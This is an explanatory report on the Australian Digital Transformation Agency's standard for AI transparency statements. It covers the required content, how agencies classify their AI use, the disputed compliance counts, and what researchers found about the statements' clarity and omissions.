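# Australia's AI transparency statements: the Digital Transformation Agency's standard and how agencies have met it

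## Who must publish a statement, and what it must say

An AI transparency statement is a short public document in which an Australian federal agency describes how it uses artificial intelligence and governs that use. Since 28 February 2025, the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government (the Policy) has required most federal agencies to keep one on their website. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on digital strategy and investment, wrote the Policy. A companion document, the Standard for AI transparency statements (the Standard), sets out what each statement must contain.

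The Policy has had two versions. Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 December 2025, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). Under version 1.1, agencies had until the end of 2024 to designate an accountable official, the person or body answerable for carrying out the Policy, according to Information Age's *Government agencies to outline AI use*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Engage responsibly*, the chapter of version 1.1 that created the duty to publish a statement, gave agencies six months to do so.

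A few bodies missed the February date because the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) had failed to reach them. In a note to the current *Standard for AI transparency statements*, the DTA names two, the Australian Accounting Standards Board and the Office of the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It first reached them on 26 March 2025, and they complied a day later. The Standard contains no penalty for lateness.

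Version 2.0 kept the duty to publish a statement and added internal duties. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, a chapter of the new version, gave agencies six months to settle a strategic position on AI. They have until mid-December 2026 to create an internal register of the AI uses that meet the Policy's risk criteria and to assign each one an accountable owner.

### Which agencies the Policy binds

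Every non-corporate Commonwealth entity, meaning a federal body that is legally part of the Commonwealth, must follow the Policy unless a defence or intelligence exception applies. These entities include all the civilian departments, the Australian Taxation Office, the Bureau of Meteorology and the Federal Court. A finance law, the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, distinguishes them from corporate Commonwealth entities, which have their own legal personality. The DTA only encourages corporate entities to apply the Policy, but the national science agency CSIRO and the National Library, which are both corporate entities, have published statements anyway. A new agency that must follow the Policy has three months to meet the Standard.

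The exceptions cover the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) has a list of who belongs to the latter. Seven bodies are on it whole:

- the Office of National Intelligence
- the Australian Signals Directorate
- the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation
- the Australian Secret Intelligence Service
- the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation
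- the Defence Intelligence Organisation
- the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission

Four more are on it only for their intelligence role and functions: the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs, the Department of Defence, and AUSTRAC, which monitors financial transactions for crime. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), the central register of links to all statements, lists the Federal Police and AUSTRAC as mandatory publishers. They must publish a statement about their ordinary AI use but can leave out their intelligence use. The Standard does not require them to say where they draw the line between the two, so a reader of the police statement cannot tell how much of the force's AI use it covers. Defence and the intelligence bodies may also publish voluntarily where that does not compromise national security.

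### What the statements are for

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* (2024) gave two reasons for the scheme at the outset: clear and consistent statements build public trust, and they make it easier to understand and compare how agencies adopt AI. Comparison is the harder aim because agencies must answer the same questions in the same terms, which is the argument for a fixed set of classes.

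In the introduction to the current Standard, the DTA describes the statements as a way for people to understand how agencies use AI, how they can expect to interact with it or be affected by it, what safeguards exist, and where to raise concerns. The introduction does not contain the words "trust" or "compare", but those two older aims still appear on the page that holds the central register, so the DTA does not seem to have dropped them.

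### What counts as AI

An agency must first decide which of its systems are AI. The DTA uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that pursues explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An output might be a forecast, a piece of text, a suggestion or a decision, and it must be able to affect the physical world or a virtual one. These systems vary in autonomy, and may or may not adapt after deployment.

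Whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on the word "infers" in the definition. A language model that drafts a letter clearly counts. A program that calculates a payment from rules that people wrote out in full may not, even if it runs without staff and thousands of people depend on the result. The DTA's 2024 classification included a note that some automated decision making may not count as AI. Even a complete transparency statement may therefore not show which government decisions are made by machines.

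### The required content

The items have changed since 2024, so the table compares the original list with the current one. The end of this section covers an intermediate version, which matters mainly for the third row.

| Subject | 2024 Standard | Current Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentions | Why the agency uses AI or is considering it | Why the agency uses AI or does not |
| Classification | By usage pattern and domain | The same, as two separate items |
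| The public | One joined item on interaction and impact, only where no human stands in between | One item on interaction and another on impact, with no such limit |
| Monitoring | Measures to monitor how well deployed systems work | How the agency monitors and maintains systems through their lifecycle |
| Protection | Efforts to identify negative impacts and protect the public from them | Safeguards that protect staff and the public |
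| Compliance with the Policy | Each requirement | An overview |
| Compliance with the law | Legislation and regulation that apply | No such item |
| Contact | A public email address for enquiries | Details such as email and phone, for enquiries and AI safety concerns |
| Date | When the agency last updated the statement | The same |

Outsiders can easily check some of these items, such as whether a statement has a date and a contact address. The monitoring and protection items are much harder to check, because the Standard sets no measure of effectiveness and does not require agencies to report results. An agency can meet the monitoring item by describing a committee. The current version of the intentions item applies even to agencies that use no AI, which must explain why they use none.

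The DTA has never required agencies to list individual use cases (specific applications of AI to a task), and every version describes the statements as "high-level". In 2024 it encouraged agencies to take stock of their use cases privately to work out the right classes, and it now adds that they may publish a register of them. Agencies also send the DTA the internal registers introduced by version 2.0 every six months, so the government will soon have a single account of its higher-risk AI uses that is far more detailed than what the public gets.

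An agency must review and update its statement at least once a year, and also whenever it significantly changes its approach to AI or any new factor materially affects the statement's accuracy. It must email the DTA each time. The statement must use plain language without technical jargon. The Standard recommends, but does not require, a link to the statement in the website's global menu, where privacy policies usually sit.

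### Usage patterns and domains

The classification of AI use by usage pattern and domain is the part of the Standard that most resembles data. A usage pattern is the kind of task an agency uses AI for, and a domain is the area of government work the task falls in.

The number of usage patterns has risen from four in 2024 to seven now. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Classification system for AI use* still listed four in a copy from 22 March 2026. By 26 August 2026 the DTA had published the new text in *Appendix D*, an annex to the Policy.

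| Usage pattern | Original definition | Current definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision making and administrative action | Guides, assesses or recommends for a human decision maker, or decides and acts with no human intervention | Makes, or "substantially and directly" informs, a decision or action that could affect someone's rights or interests, including a refusal or failure to act |
| Analytics for insights (now "Analytics") | Finds, produces or interprets insights through data analysis, predictive modelling or reporting tools | Finds patterns, forecasts outcomes or makes recommendations to support decisions based on evidence |
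| Workplace productivity | Automates routine tasks, manages workflows and helps communication | Supports routine work without materially changing business processes or administrative outcomes |
| Image processing | Picks out patterns and objects in images, such as faces, for official purposes | Identifies, classifies, detects or verifies objects in visual information for official purposes |
| Strategic support | None | Helps with research, policy drafting, synthesis and advice |
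| Workflow automation | None | Carries out predefined processes with limited discretion, such as routing requests or updating records |
| Coding | None | Helps write, test, debug and document software |

The three additions mostly cover uses that would previously have gone in the productivity class, the obvious place for any office use of a chatbot. The change to the first pattern matters more to the public. In both versions, this pattern includes AI that advises an official and AI that decides alone, so a tick against it doesn't show which kind an agency uses, which is what most people would want to know. But the current definition has a much longer list of examples, including risk scoring, case triage and recommended enforcement actions. An agency that had filed a risk model under analytics, where the 2024 text put "risk detection systems", may now have to move it. The boundary is still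 unclear because "risk analysis" and "fraud detection" remain examples of analytics, and an agency has to judge for itself whether a score informs a decision substantially and directly.

The six domains have kept their names throughout.

- Service delivery covers services to the public, from chatbots and multilingual help to the systems that staff use to deliver those services.
- Compliance and fraud detection covers the search for patterns or anomalies in data, as in checks on payments or tax risk models.
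- Law enforcement, intelligence and security covers the analysis of information to identify risks and support investigations. The 2024 definition centred on predicting and preventing crime. The current one also takes in the protection of government systems, with cyber security monitoring as an example.
- Policy and legal covers the analysis of policies, legislation and legal documents, and advice on them.
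- Scientific covers complex datasets, modelling and simulation, as in weather forecasting or public health surveillance.
- Corporate and enabling covers the agency's own housekeeping: human resources, finance, procurement, communications, records and IT.

An agency may put one use case in several patterns and several domains, but the Standard does not require it to say which patterns apply to which domains. If an agency reports decision making and image processing among its patterns, and compliance and scientific work among its domains, the reader cannot tell whether it uses AI for decision making in compliance or in scientific work.

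### A worked example: the Fair Work Ombudsman

The Fair Work Ombudsman, the federal workplace regulator, does connect them. It crosses domains with usage patterns in a grid, which is more than the Standard asks. The APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* (2026), a page in a public archive that saves each revision of agencies' statements, holds the version of 24 August 2026. It uses the original four patterns. The archive rebuilt the grid from the agency's PDF. It appears here with shortened labels, and with a "Yes" wherever the agency wrote "Internal use":

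| Domain | Decisions | Analytics | Productivity | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services to the public | | | | |
| Compliance and fraud | Yes | Yes | | |
| Law enforcement and security | | | Yes | |
| Policy and law | Yes | Yes | | |
| Science | | | | |
| Corporate | Yes | Yes | | |

The table's rows are more reliable than its columns, because conversion from PDF can drop empty cells and shift entries sideways. That may have happened here, since the corporate row has nothing under workplace productivity. This would be odd for an agency that put staff through a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and named workplace productivity as one of its two usage patterns in 2025. It is safer to say only that the agency reports two kinds of AI use in compliance work, two in policy and legal work, two in corporate work and one in law enforcement and security, without specifying the kinds.

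If the columns are right, the first filled cell shows that the Fair Work Ombudsman uses AI internally in compliance work, in a way that supports or makes decisions. Its *AI transparency statement*, the web page that introduces the document, adds that AI is advisory and that authorised staff make all decisions on compliance, enforcement and entitlements, which rules out AI fining employers by itself.

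That cell doesn't give the product, data source, number of cases or error rate. The tool might summarise payroll records for an inspector, or it might rank complaints so that some employers get a visit and others never do. "Internal use" could describe either. The compliance row has one entry in the version that the agency dated 27 February 2026, which is saved in ANU Cybernetics' *Fair Work Ombudsman* (2026), an earlier copy of the same tracking page. By August the row has two entries. The agency seems to have started using AI in a second way in its core regulatory work, and the only public record of this is the two words added to the table.

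The agency covers compliance in more detail. It lists eleven requirements of the Policy and answers "Yes" to each, with notes. Several notes qualify the answer. The naming of use case owners and the impact assessments are "in progress", and staff training was about 95% complete in June 2026. The deadline for naming use case owners had not yet arrived, so the answers are less evasive than they sound. The notes are the useful part, but the Standard now requires only an "overview", so an agency could leave them out.

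The agency's statements about public interaction are harder to follow. Its first, of 28 February 2025, mentioned a chatbot that helped people find information on its website. A year later, the agency wrote that it did not use AI that the public may directly interact with. It may have switched the chatbot off or stopped counting it as AI, but the later statement doesn't explain the change. In August 2026 the agency changed the sentence again, and it now denies only interaction or significant impact "without human review".

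### How the question about the public changed

Those last three words came from the DTA. The Standard has had three wordings on this point.

In 2024 the DTA asked agencies to classify any use in which people might deal directly with AI, or feel a significant impact from it, "without a human intermediary or intervention". A copy of its *Standard for AI transparency statements* from 11 May 2026 still covers both cases in one clause but refers to "AI or its outputs without human review". That wording probably dates from 15 December 2025, because the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced that it had revised the Standard along with version 2.0 of the Policy. Sometime between 11 May and 30 August 2026, the DTA split the clause into two items and removed the reference to human review.

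The joined clause had two weaknesses. Agencies could answer its two different questions in a single sentence, and they often did so by repeating the clause in the negative. The more serious weakness was the qualifier about human review. If a model scores benefit claims for risk and an officer looks at each score before acting, a claimant may still lose money partly because of the score. Under the first two wordings, the agency could fairly leave this use out of its statement because the officer had looked at the score. The second wording added "or its outputs", which covered more kinds of effect, but the "human review" qualifier still excluded most of them, and the DTA did not define how much checking counts as review.

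Under the current wording, the agency must state whether the public may directly interact with AI or its outputs. It must separately state whether any use may significantly impact the public and, if so, add a brief overview. The answer no longer depends on whether the officer checks the score. "State whether" also requires a reply when the answer is no, which the older "classification of use where" did not clearly do. The DTA has not defined "significantly", so an agency that wants to answer no still has some discretion.

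The first two versions of the Standard required a statement to cover compliance with applicable legislation and regulation, but the current version drops this item entirely. The loss is probably small, because agencies have to obey the law whether or not they say so, and the item never required them to name the laws. Still, it was the one place where a reader might have found out which statute allows an agency to use AI in a decision.

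The Standard sets no date by which existing statements must switch to the new questions. It does not list a change in the Standard as a trigger for an update, though an agency could read one as a new factor that affects accuracy. The annual review is therefore the only firm deadline. The Fair Work Ombudsman last revised its statement on 24 August 2026, in the old form, so it could leave its answer about human review unchanged until August 2027.

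## How many agencies published, and why the counts differ

In October 2025, University of Sydney law researchers Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall put compliance with the publishing rule at around 45% in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*. Ten days later, the DTA sent them a list that recorded a published statement for every agency bound by the rule. The researchers and the DTA mostly agreed about which statements existed, but disagreed about which bodies should have had one.

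### Checking and enforcement

The DTA learns of a statement when the publishing agency emails it a link. The original Standard used "should" for this step, which the DTA later changed to "must". On its central register of links, the DTA says it will periodically check that the links are correct, but that it "does not validate or endorse individual statements". A count of published statements therefore doesn't show whether they contain what the Standard requires.

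An agency that publishes nothing faces no penalty. A court is unlikely to help either, according to *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026), the full report of the same research from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). The natural route would be judicial review, in which a court decides whether the government acted lawfully. But the executive issued the Policy and Parliament never enacted it, and Australian courts have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a policy rather than a statute. The report cites two 1980s cases for this, *Kioa v West* and *Minister for Arts, Heritage and Environment v Peko-Wallsend*.

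Some related duties are statutory. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to privacy law requires many federal agencies to publish information about automated decision making in their privacy policies. Weatherall and colleagues also think the Freedom of Information Act arguably covers some uses of AI, because it already requires agencies to publish their decision-making powers and the rules they apply.

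Other governments have gone further. Bello y Villarino and colleagues point to the United States, where federal agencies had to assess and publicly register their AI systems or stop using them. The United Kingdom has a mandatory register, but many departments left their systems off it, so a requirement may not achieve much without a penalty for ignoring it.

### The published figures

The deadline was Friday 28 February 2025. *Dozens of Agencies Miss Major AI Transparency Deadline* (Sadler, 2025) reported that 55 bound agencies had published by the following Monday and 37 had not, which puts the share at 60% of 92. Information Age also gave the figure of 55, but as the number that met the deadline, so a few of those agencies may have published over the weekend. *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, a review of the early statements by the law firm Mallesons, gives 60% without the underlying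 numbers. This is probably the same count and shouldn't be taken as independent confirmation.

The later figures come from the researchers and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA (2026) reported when it announced the central register that all 94 agencies bound by the standard had published statements, and that 20 others had done so voluntarily.

| Date | Source | Statements | Counted against | Share |
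| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 February 2025 | Mallesons | Not given | Bound agencies | 60% |
| 3 March 2025 | Sadler | 55 | 92 bound agencies | 60% |
| 27 October 2025 | Bello y Villarino and colleagues | 101 | 224 entries on a list of federal bodies | 45% |
| 6 November 2025 | DTA list, described by Weatherall and colleagues | 92 | 92 bound agencies | 100% |
| 10 February 2026 | Weatherall and colleagues | 110 | 208 bodies, bound or not | 53% |
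| 31 March 2026 | Digital Transformation Agency | 94, plus 20 voluntary | 94 bound agencies | 100% |

The 60% and 100% figures are compatible because the late agencies had eight months to publish before the DTA drew up its November list, but the 45% figure is harder to explain.

### How the researchers searched

When the researchers began in August 2025, they could not find a central collection of statements or a list of the agencies that had to publish one, so they started from a list of federal bodies supplied by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and freedom of information. The list had 224 entries, of which 221 appeared to be unique. One was the office of Attorney-General, which has no website separate from the department's. The researchers matched 198 entries to websites.

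Their first search imitated what a technically capable member of the public could do without such a list. They wrote code that ran repeated Google searches for government pages with "transparency statement" in the title and extracted the text of 29 statements. When they changed the code to collect links instead of text, it returned 110 results.

The October article gave 29 as the number of agencies with "easily identifiable" statements, which seems too harsh. Weatherall and colleagues later explained that the code may have missed statements in PDFs, on pages that load their content late and in sections that open with a click. A person using a browser would find these much more easily.

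The second search covered the bodies' own websites, first with code and then by hand, and found 101 links. The researchers trusted this result more because they could match each statement to a body.

After the October article, the DTA contacted the researchers through the Information Commissioner's office, and on 6 November it shared its list of 92 agencies, without links. Eleven of the 92 were missing from the researchers' data. Ten of those had never been on the Commissioner's list, including the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Australian National Audit Office.

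The eleventh was the Bureau of Meteorology, whose statement the researchers had looked for but not found. They guessed that it had been on the test version of the bureau's new website, which replaced the old one on 22 October. The Digital Transformation Agency's *List of AI transparency statement URLs* (2026), released under freedom of information law, shows that they were at least partly right. It gives two addresses where the DTA first recorded the statement, one on the test site and the other for a page of corporate documents on the old site.

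With these additions the researchers had 110 statements, although adding ten to the earlier 101 gives 111, so their figures contain a small error. They found no statement for about 100 bodies. From these they removed bodies that were clearly corporations, courts, international bodies, or defence and intelligence agencies, along with some that another agency's statement might cover. That left 30 bodies that the Policy might bind but for which they found no statement.

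### Who counts as bound

The October calculation can be rerun using the DTA's list as the denominator. If 11 of the 92 bound agencies on that list were missing from the researchers' data, the researchers had already found the other 81, or 88%, on their own. Excluding the ten missing agencies that were not on the Commissioner's list raises the share to 81 of 82, or 99%. The same search therefore gives 45%, 88% or 99%, depending almost entirely on which bodies are counted.

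Bello y Villarino and colleagues warned in October that publication was only recommended for some bodies on their list, such as corporate and defence agencies, and that some agencies might share a statement. But they still called the 45% a "compliance rate", even though bodies that were only recommended to publish could not be non-compliant for not doing so.

The researchers' list of 30 has a similar problem. Even after filtering, more than half of its entries are corporate Commonwealth entities, which the Policy only encourages to publish. They include the Reserve Bank, the National Gallery, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the National Disability Insurance Agency. Information Age reported in March 2025 that the disability agency was "encouraged" to apply the Policy. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which Weatherall and colleagues single out as one that should be bound, is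 also a corporate entity. Most of the other entries are small offices, councils and tribunals, such as the Merit Protection Commissioner and the Takeovers Panel, and a larger agency's statement may cover some of them.

The researchers also listed 23 bodies that had published a statement but were not on the DTA's list. They could not easily see why most of these would not be bound. At least seven of them, including the National Library, Screen Australia and the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, now appear on the central register as volunteers.

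The researchers do seem to have found one real omission, the Net Zero Economy Authority. It is among the 30 (listed as an "Agency"), and by March 2026 it was on the DTA's register as a mandatory publisher. The Australian Skills Quality Authority, one of the 23, is also on the register as mandatory. But the DTA may already have listed it in November under its other name, the National Vocational Education and Training Regulator, which the researchers may not have recognised.

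According to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (ADM+S, 2026), a summary on the research centre's website, the DTA treats the 30 bodies as out of scope. Johnson (2026), in the local news story *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, published the same day, says this of only some of them. The Net Zero case suggests that Johnson's wording is safer.

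Conversely, the DTA counts five bodies that serve Parliament, including the departments of the Senate and the House of Representatives, as bound. The researchers would leave them out because they are not part of the executive. Information Age described the Australian Federal Police as an exempt agency that had published voluntarily, whereas the DTA lists it as required to publish.

If the researchers were right about all 30 agencies, the publication rate would be 91 out of 121, or 75%, because they could confirm statements for 91 agencies on the DTA's November list. That rate is probably too low, since many of the 30 are corporate. It is reasonable to accept that nearly all the agencies the Policy clearly binds had published by late 2025.

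### Finding a statement

Weatherall and colleagues' criticism that the statements are hard to find is better supported than the compliance rate they reported. They found that "very few" agencies had followed the advice to link the statement from the website's global menu, though they give no number.

The web addresses on the Digital Transformation Agency's released list indicate where some agencies put their statements. The Australian Federal Police put its statement among the features in its news centre. The National Emergency Management Agency used a page of privacy disclosures, and the National Competition Council used a page of statutory reporting. The Australian Communications and Media Authority placed its statement partway down a page about its planning and priorities. A search engine can find most of these statements, but someone browsing an agency's site may not think to look there.

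The web addresses of statements also change. For 18 of the 94 agencies on the released list, the current address differs from the one the DTA first recorded. Some changes were improvements, such as when the Workplace Gender Equality Agency replaced a PDF with a web page. Others happened because an agency redesigned its website or published a new version of the document. Anyone who had saved the old link might have reached a dead page or an outdated text.

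### Errors in the DTA's records

The list that the DTA gave the researchers in November 2025 included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, apparently as one of the bodies that had published a statement. The researchers could not find a statement or a website for it, and the government's directory records that it closed in 2014. The agency is unlikely to have emailed a link a decade after closing. More likely, someone copied its name from an old list of agencies and marked the whole list as complete. The list released in 2026 does not include the agency.

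By contrast, the two accounting and auditing standards boards existed but did not hear from the DTA until almost four weeks after the deadline. The DTA blames "administrative issues" that affected "a small number of entities", so other agencies may also have heard late. If the DTA counted the boards among the 37 late agencies in early March, it caused some of the lateness itself.

The claim of full compliance also doesn't show how late some agencies were. Weatherall and colleagues reproduce the publication dates the DTA recorded for the 11 agencies missing from their data. These include 6 March 2025 for the Royal Australian Mint, 2 July for the Department of the House of Representatives and 21 July for the Audit Office. The dates may be for updates, because agencies must also email the DTA when they update a statement. If they are first publication dates, the Audit Office was nearly five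 months late.

Readers often can't tell from a statement whether the agency published on time, because the Standard requires only the date of the last update. The media regulator's statement used to say it was first published in February 2025. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority* captured a revision on 28 April 2026 that replaced this date with the month of the latest review, February 2026. The change was within the rules, but it removed the agency's own evidence that it had published on time.

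### The political reaction and the central register

The federal opposition took up the 45% figure within two days. Hawke and Paterson (2025), in *Labor's Secrecy Culture Extends to AI*, accused the government of secrecy and inertia. Senator James Paterson, the opposition's public service spokesman, said that most agencies were ignoring the Policy and that the government was "letting them get away with it".

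Their release wrongly describes the Policy as binding on all federal agencies and treats every body without a statement as a failure. It omits the researchers' caveats about voluntary publishers. The complaint that nothing happened to agencies that failed to publish was fair, though the first count after the deadline would have supported it better than the 45% figure.

In *Dozens of Australian government agencies miss AI transparency deadlines*, a report for the national broadcaster ABC, Wilson connected the missed deadlines with the government's choice to rely on existing laws and have agencies police their own AI use, instead of passing a single AI law with binding rules, as in Europe. The argument is that bodies that were late with a short document about their own AI might not be ready to oversee AI in the industries they regulate.

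The DTA answered the researchers' charge that agencies had not published by sending them the list of 92. The list did not help the public find the statements, because the DTA had not put it online. In their February 2026 report, Weatherall and colleagues asked for one central page linking to all statements, with mandatory and voluntary ones separated. They also wanted the DTA to consider what consequences agencies should face for not complying, and at least to note when it has doubts about a statement.

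The central register, whose first version is dated 26 March 2026, met the first of these requests. It groups the statements by ministerial portfolio and lists volunteers separately, so the public no longer has to guess which agencies are bound or search their websites one by one. The DTA did not take up the idea of marking doubtful statements, and the register carries a disclaimer that it does not validate any of them. Lauren Mills, an acting deputy chief executive of the DTA, said that the register would let the agency track major updates "as they happen". The agency was also exploring how to make sure that statements are kept up to date.

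The number of bound agencies will keep changing as the government creates and merges bodies. The draft *Treasury Laws Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) would replace the two standards boards and the Financial Reporting Council, which is one of the researchers' 30, with a new body called External Reporting Australia. The new body has already published a statement, dated 26 November 2026 and saved in APS AI Tracker's *External Reporting Australia*. If the DTA counts the new body in place of the two boards and nothing else changes, its count will fall from 94 to 93 even though no agency will have failed to publish.

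## What the statements tell the public

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) does not validate what agencies write, so most of the evidence on the statements' content comes from two academic studies. For the ADM+S report of February 2026, one team member read all 110 statements the team had collected. Weatherall and colleagues recorded whether each agency used AI, whether it identified an accountable official and how it described the public's contact with AI. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,923 sentences into ten topics. The sentences came from 101 statements they had collected separately in November 2025. Several of these researchers work at CSIRO, which has published its own statement.

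Both teams read statements from 2025, so their results describe how agencies answered the original Standard.

### What agencies left out

| What Weatherall and colleagues found | Statements, out of 110 | Of these, from agencies using AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency reports no AI use | 14 | None |
| Unclear whether the agency uses AI | 5 | Unknown |
| No mention of an accountable official | 11 | 8 |
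| Official appointed, but no role or contact details | 7 | Not given |
| No mention of human oversight | 14 | 7 |
| Repeats or paraphrases the Standard's joined clause on the public | 19 | Not given |

Apart from the agencies in the first two rows, 91 clearly used AI, and seven of those (8%) wrote nothing about human oversight. Weatherall and colleagues consider this probably the most serious omission, because the Standard required agencies to cover it. Their judgement may be slightly too strict, because the 2024 wording did not clearly require a reply from agencies that had nothing to classify.

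The finding on accountable officials is weaker, because agencies had to tell the DTA who their official was but, as Mallesons points out, nothing explicitly required them to tell the public. Publishing the official's details still helps someone with a question. The Australian Research Council gives its official's name, phone number and email address, while seven agencies wrote only that they had appointed somebody.

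The count of agencies that use no AI may be too high. Mallesons found one agency that denied using AI although its website could read text aloud, which the firm counts as AI. Other agencies were vague about whether they had started using it. The Office of the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, wrote that it "may employ AI" in software engineering, data analytics and office work, which could describe current practice or a plan. Many agencies wrote that they were only running trials and would publish details later, but the Standard makes no exception for trials.

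Weatherall and colleagues do not report that a second reader checked the coding. Such a check is hardly needed for coding whether a statement mentions an official, but it matters more for coding whether a sentence paraphrases the Standard.

They also found what they call "literal compliance", which no checklist would catch. An agency can satisfy the wording of a requirement and still tell the reader very little. The Australian Federal Police wrote that it was "exploring opportunities to enrich data" so that staff could process large amounts of it. That might mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who will commit a crime. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry listed many uses, but in terms as general as understanding "patterns and trends in large data sets".

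### Length, language and coverage

The statements are short, with a median length of 498 words. That is about a ninth of the median for the 50 mobile app privacy policies that Pan and colleagues used as a comparison.

The statements are still hard to read. The Flesch-Kincaid formula turns sentence length and syllables per word into a school grade, and the median statement scored 14.2, which is college level and almost the same as the score for the privacy policies. The average sentence has only about 19 words, so the score must come mostly from long words. A document about artificial intelligence can't avoid some of these, and the formula probably exaggerates the difficulty a little.

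Pan and colleagues also tested the statements against the government's style manual. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to score each statement out of 4, with one point each for simple words, control of jargon, personal pronouns and inclusive language. The statements averaged 1.55. Fifty other public documents from the same government websites, such as privacy policies and copyright notices, averaged 1.84.

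This result needs some caution because GPT-5's marking was harsh and was checked on only ten statements. One experienced researcher did the check, and the agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). GPT-5 was instructed to be strict, and the words treated as bureaucratic included "assess" and "prepare". No statement got the point for simple words and every statement got the one for inclusive language, so the average depends entirely on pronouns (52% passed) and jargon (5% passed). The comparison with other government documents is more useful than the score itself, because GPT-5 marked both sets in the same way. It suggests that the statements are slightly worse than ordinary government writing.

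The sentence coding shows which topics agencies covered:

| Topic | Statements that cover it | Average passages per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with regulations | 100% | 8.2 |
| Updates | 98% | 3.0 |
| Contact details | 94% | 1.7 |
| Monitoring measures | 92% | 3.6 |
| Usage patterns | 91% | 3.4 |
| Usage domains | 80% | 2.8 |
| Reasons for using AI | 79% | 1.7 |
| Impact on the public | 74% | 1.6 |
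| General introduction | 58% | 1.2 |
| Definition of AI | 41% | 0.7 |

The statements contain about five times as many passages on compliance as on how AI affects the public. The Standard did not require an introduction or a definition, so leaving them out does not breach it. It did require agencies to name the domains in which they use AI, which a fifth of the statements fail to do.

Pan and colleagues count a topic as covered if a statement has a single passage on it, and even a remark that the agency uses no AI can count. High coverage therefore does not mean good disclosure, and they do not present it as a measure of accountability. For example, they found monitoring measures in 92% of statements, whereas Weatherall and colleagues found that "very few" set out how the agency monitors or evaluates its AI. Both findings can be right, because Pan and colleagues' monitoring category includes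 staff training, internal policies and the appointment of an accountable official, all of which an agency could mention without anyone having tested whether its AI works.

### Treasury and IP Australia

Treasury was one of the 19 agencies that repeated the joined clause. It denied having any AI that people might "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". Weatherall and colleagues point out that this could describe any of three situations:

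- The public does not interact directly with Treasury's AI.
- AI may affect the public, but not significantly.
- The public does interact with AI, or feels a significant impact from it, but a person intervenes at some point.

A reader could therefore take Treasury's sentence as denying any contact with the public, or as admitting that AI, under some kind of supervision, significantly affects people. Weatherall and colleagues mostly blame the Standard for this ambiguity, since Treasury answered the question it was asked.

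Treasury seems to have used AI in mundane ways. It classified its use as workplace productivity and mentioned only Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It replaced the sentence in a revision dated 28 February 2026, 18 days after the ADM+S report came out. Treasury now writes that its AI does not interact directly with the public, that AI makes no decisions and that humans oversee all use. The new wording is much clearer about contact with the public but does not mention significant impact. The trade promotion agency Austrade still had a version of the old clause in June 2026.

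By contrast, IP Australia, which registers patents and trade marks, said in its statement that the public interacts directly with a fully automated tool for checking trade marks. Weatherall and colleagues found that specific use cases like this one were the most useful information in the statements they read.

A reader who knows about the tool, TM Checker, can look up the details elsewhere. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trade Mark Checker simplifies IP for business* explains that it uses image and language models to warn a business that its proposed trade mark may be too similar to others or not distinctive enough. The tool ran about 760,000 checks between May 2022 and July 2025. IP Australia's *TM Checker privacy* tells users to treat the results as a guide only and discloses that the agency trains the tool partly on what they enter.

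The contrast is a little unfair to other agencies. It is easy to be open about a free, popular service whose results aren't binding. An agency that uses AI to look for fraud has better reasons to withhold details.

### Automated systems that do not count as AI

An agency can leave a system out of its statement if the system follows fixed rules, because the official definition of AI requires inference. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO, 2025), for example, does not count "rules-based analytics, which are often if-then statements" as AI. This is within the rules, and the ATO is more open than most agencies, which do not define AI.

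Fixed rules can do serious harm, though. Robodebt, the discontinued federal program that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, calculated many debts by averaging a person's annual income across the year. An averaging formula does not infer anything, so an agency could probably run a similar program today without mentioning it in a transparency statement.

Pan and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an agency trains a model on past data, turns the result into a fixed set of rules and then runs only the rules. The system would look rules-based but would keep any bias in the data. They give no example of an agency doing this, and the ATO's wording might cover such a system, because the ATO counts any application of machine learning as AI.

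The new Privacy Act duty of disclosure, which starts on 10 December 2026, should cover part of the gap, because automated decision making does not have to involve AI. iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use* applies the term to systems ranging from simple benefit calculators to machine learning. A system that decides a claim by fixed rules should therefore fall under the duty. It is less clear whether the duty covers a rules-based program that only chooses which cases an official looks at first. A reader who wants the full picture will have to read each agency's privacy policy as well as its statement.

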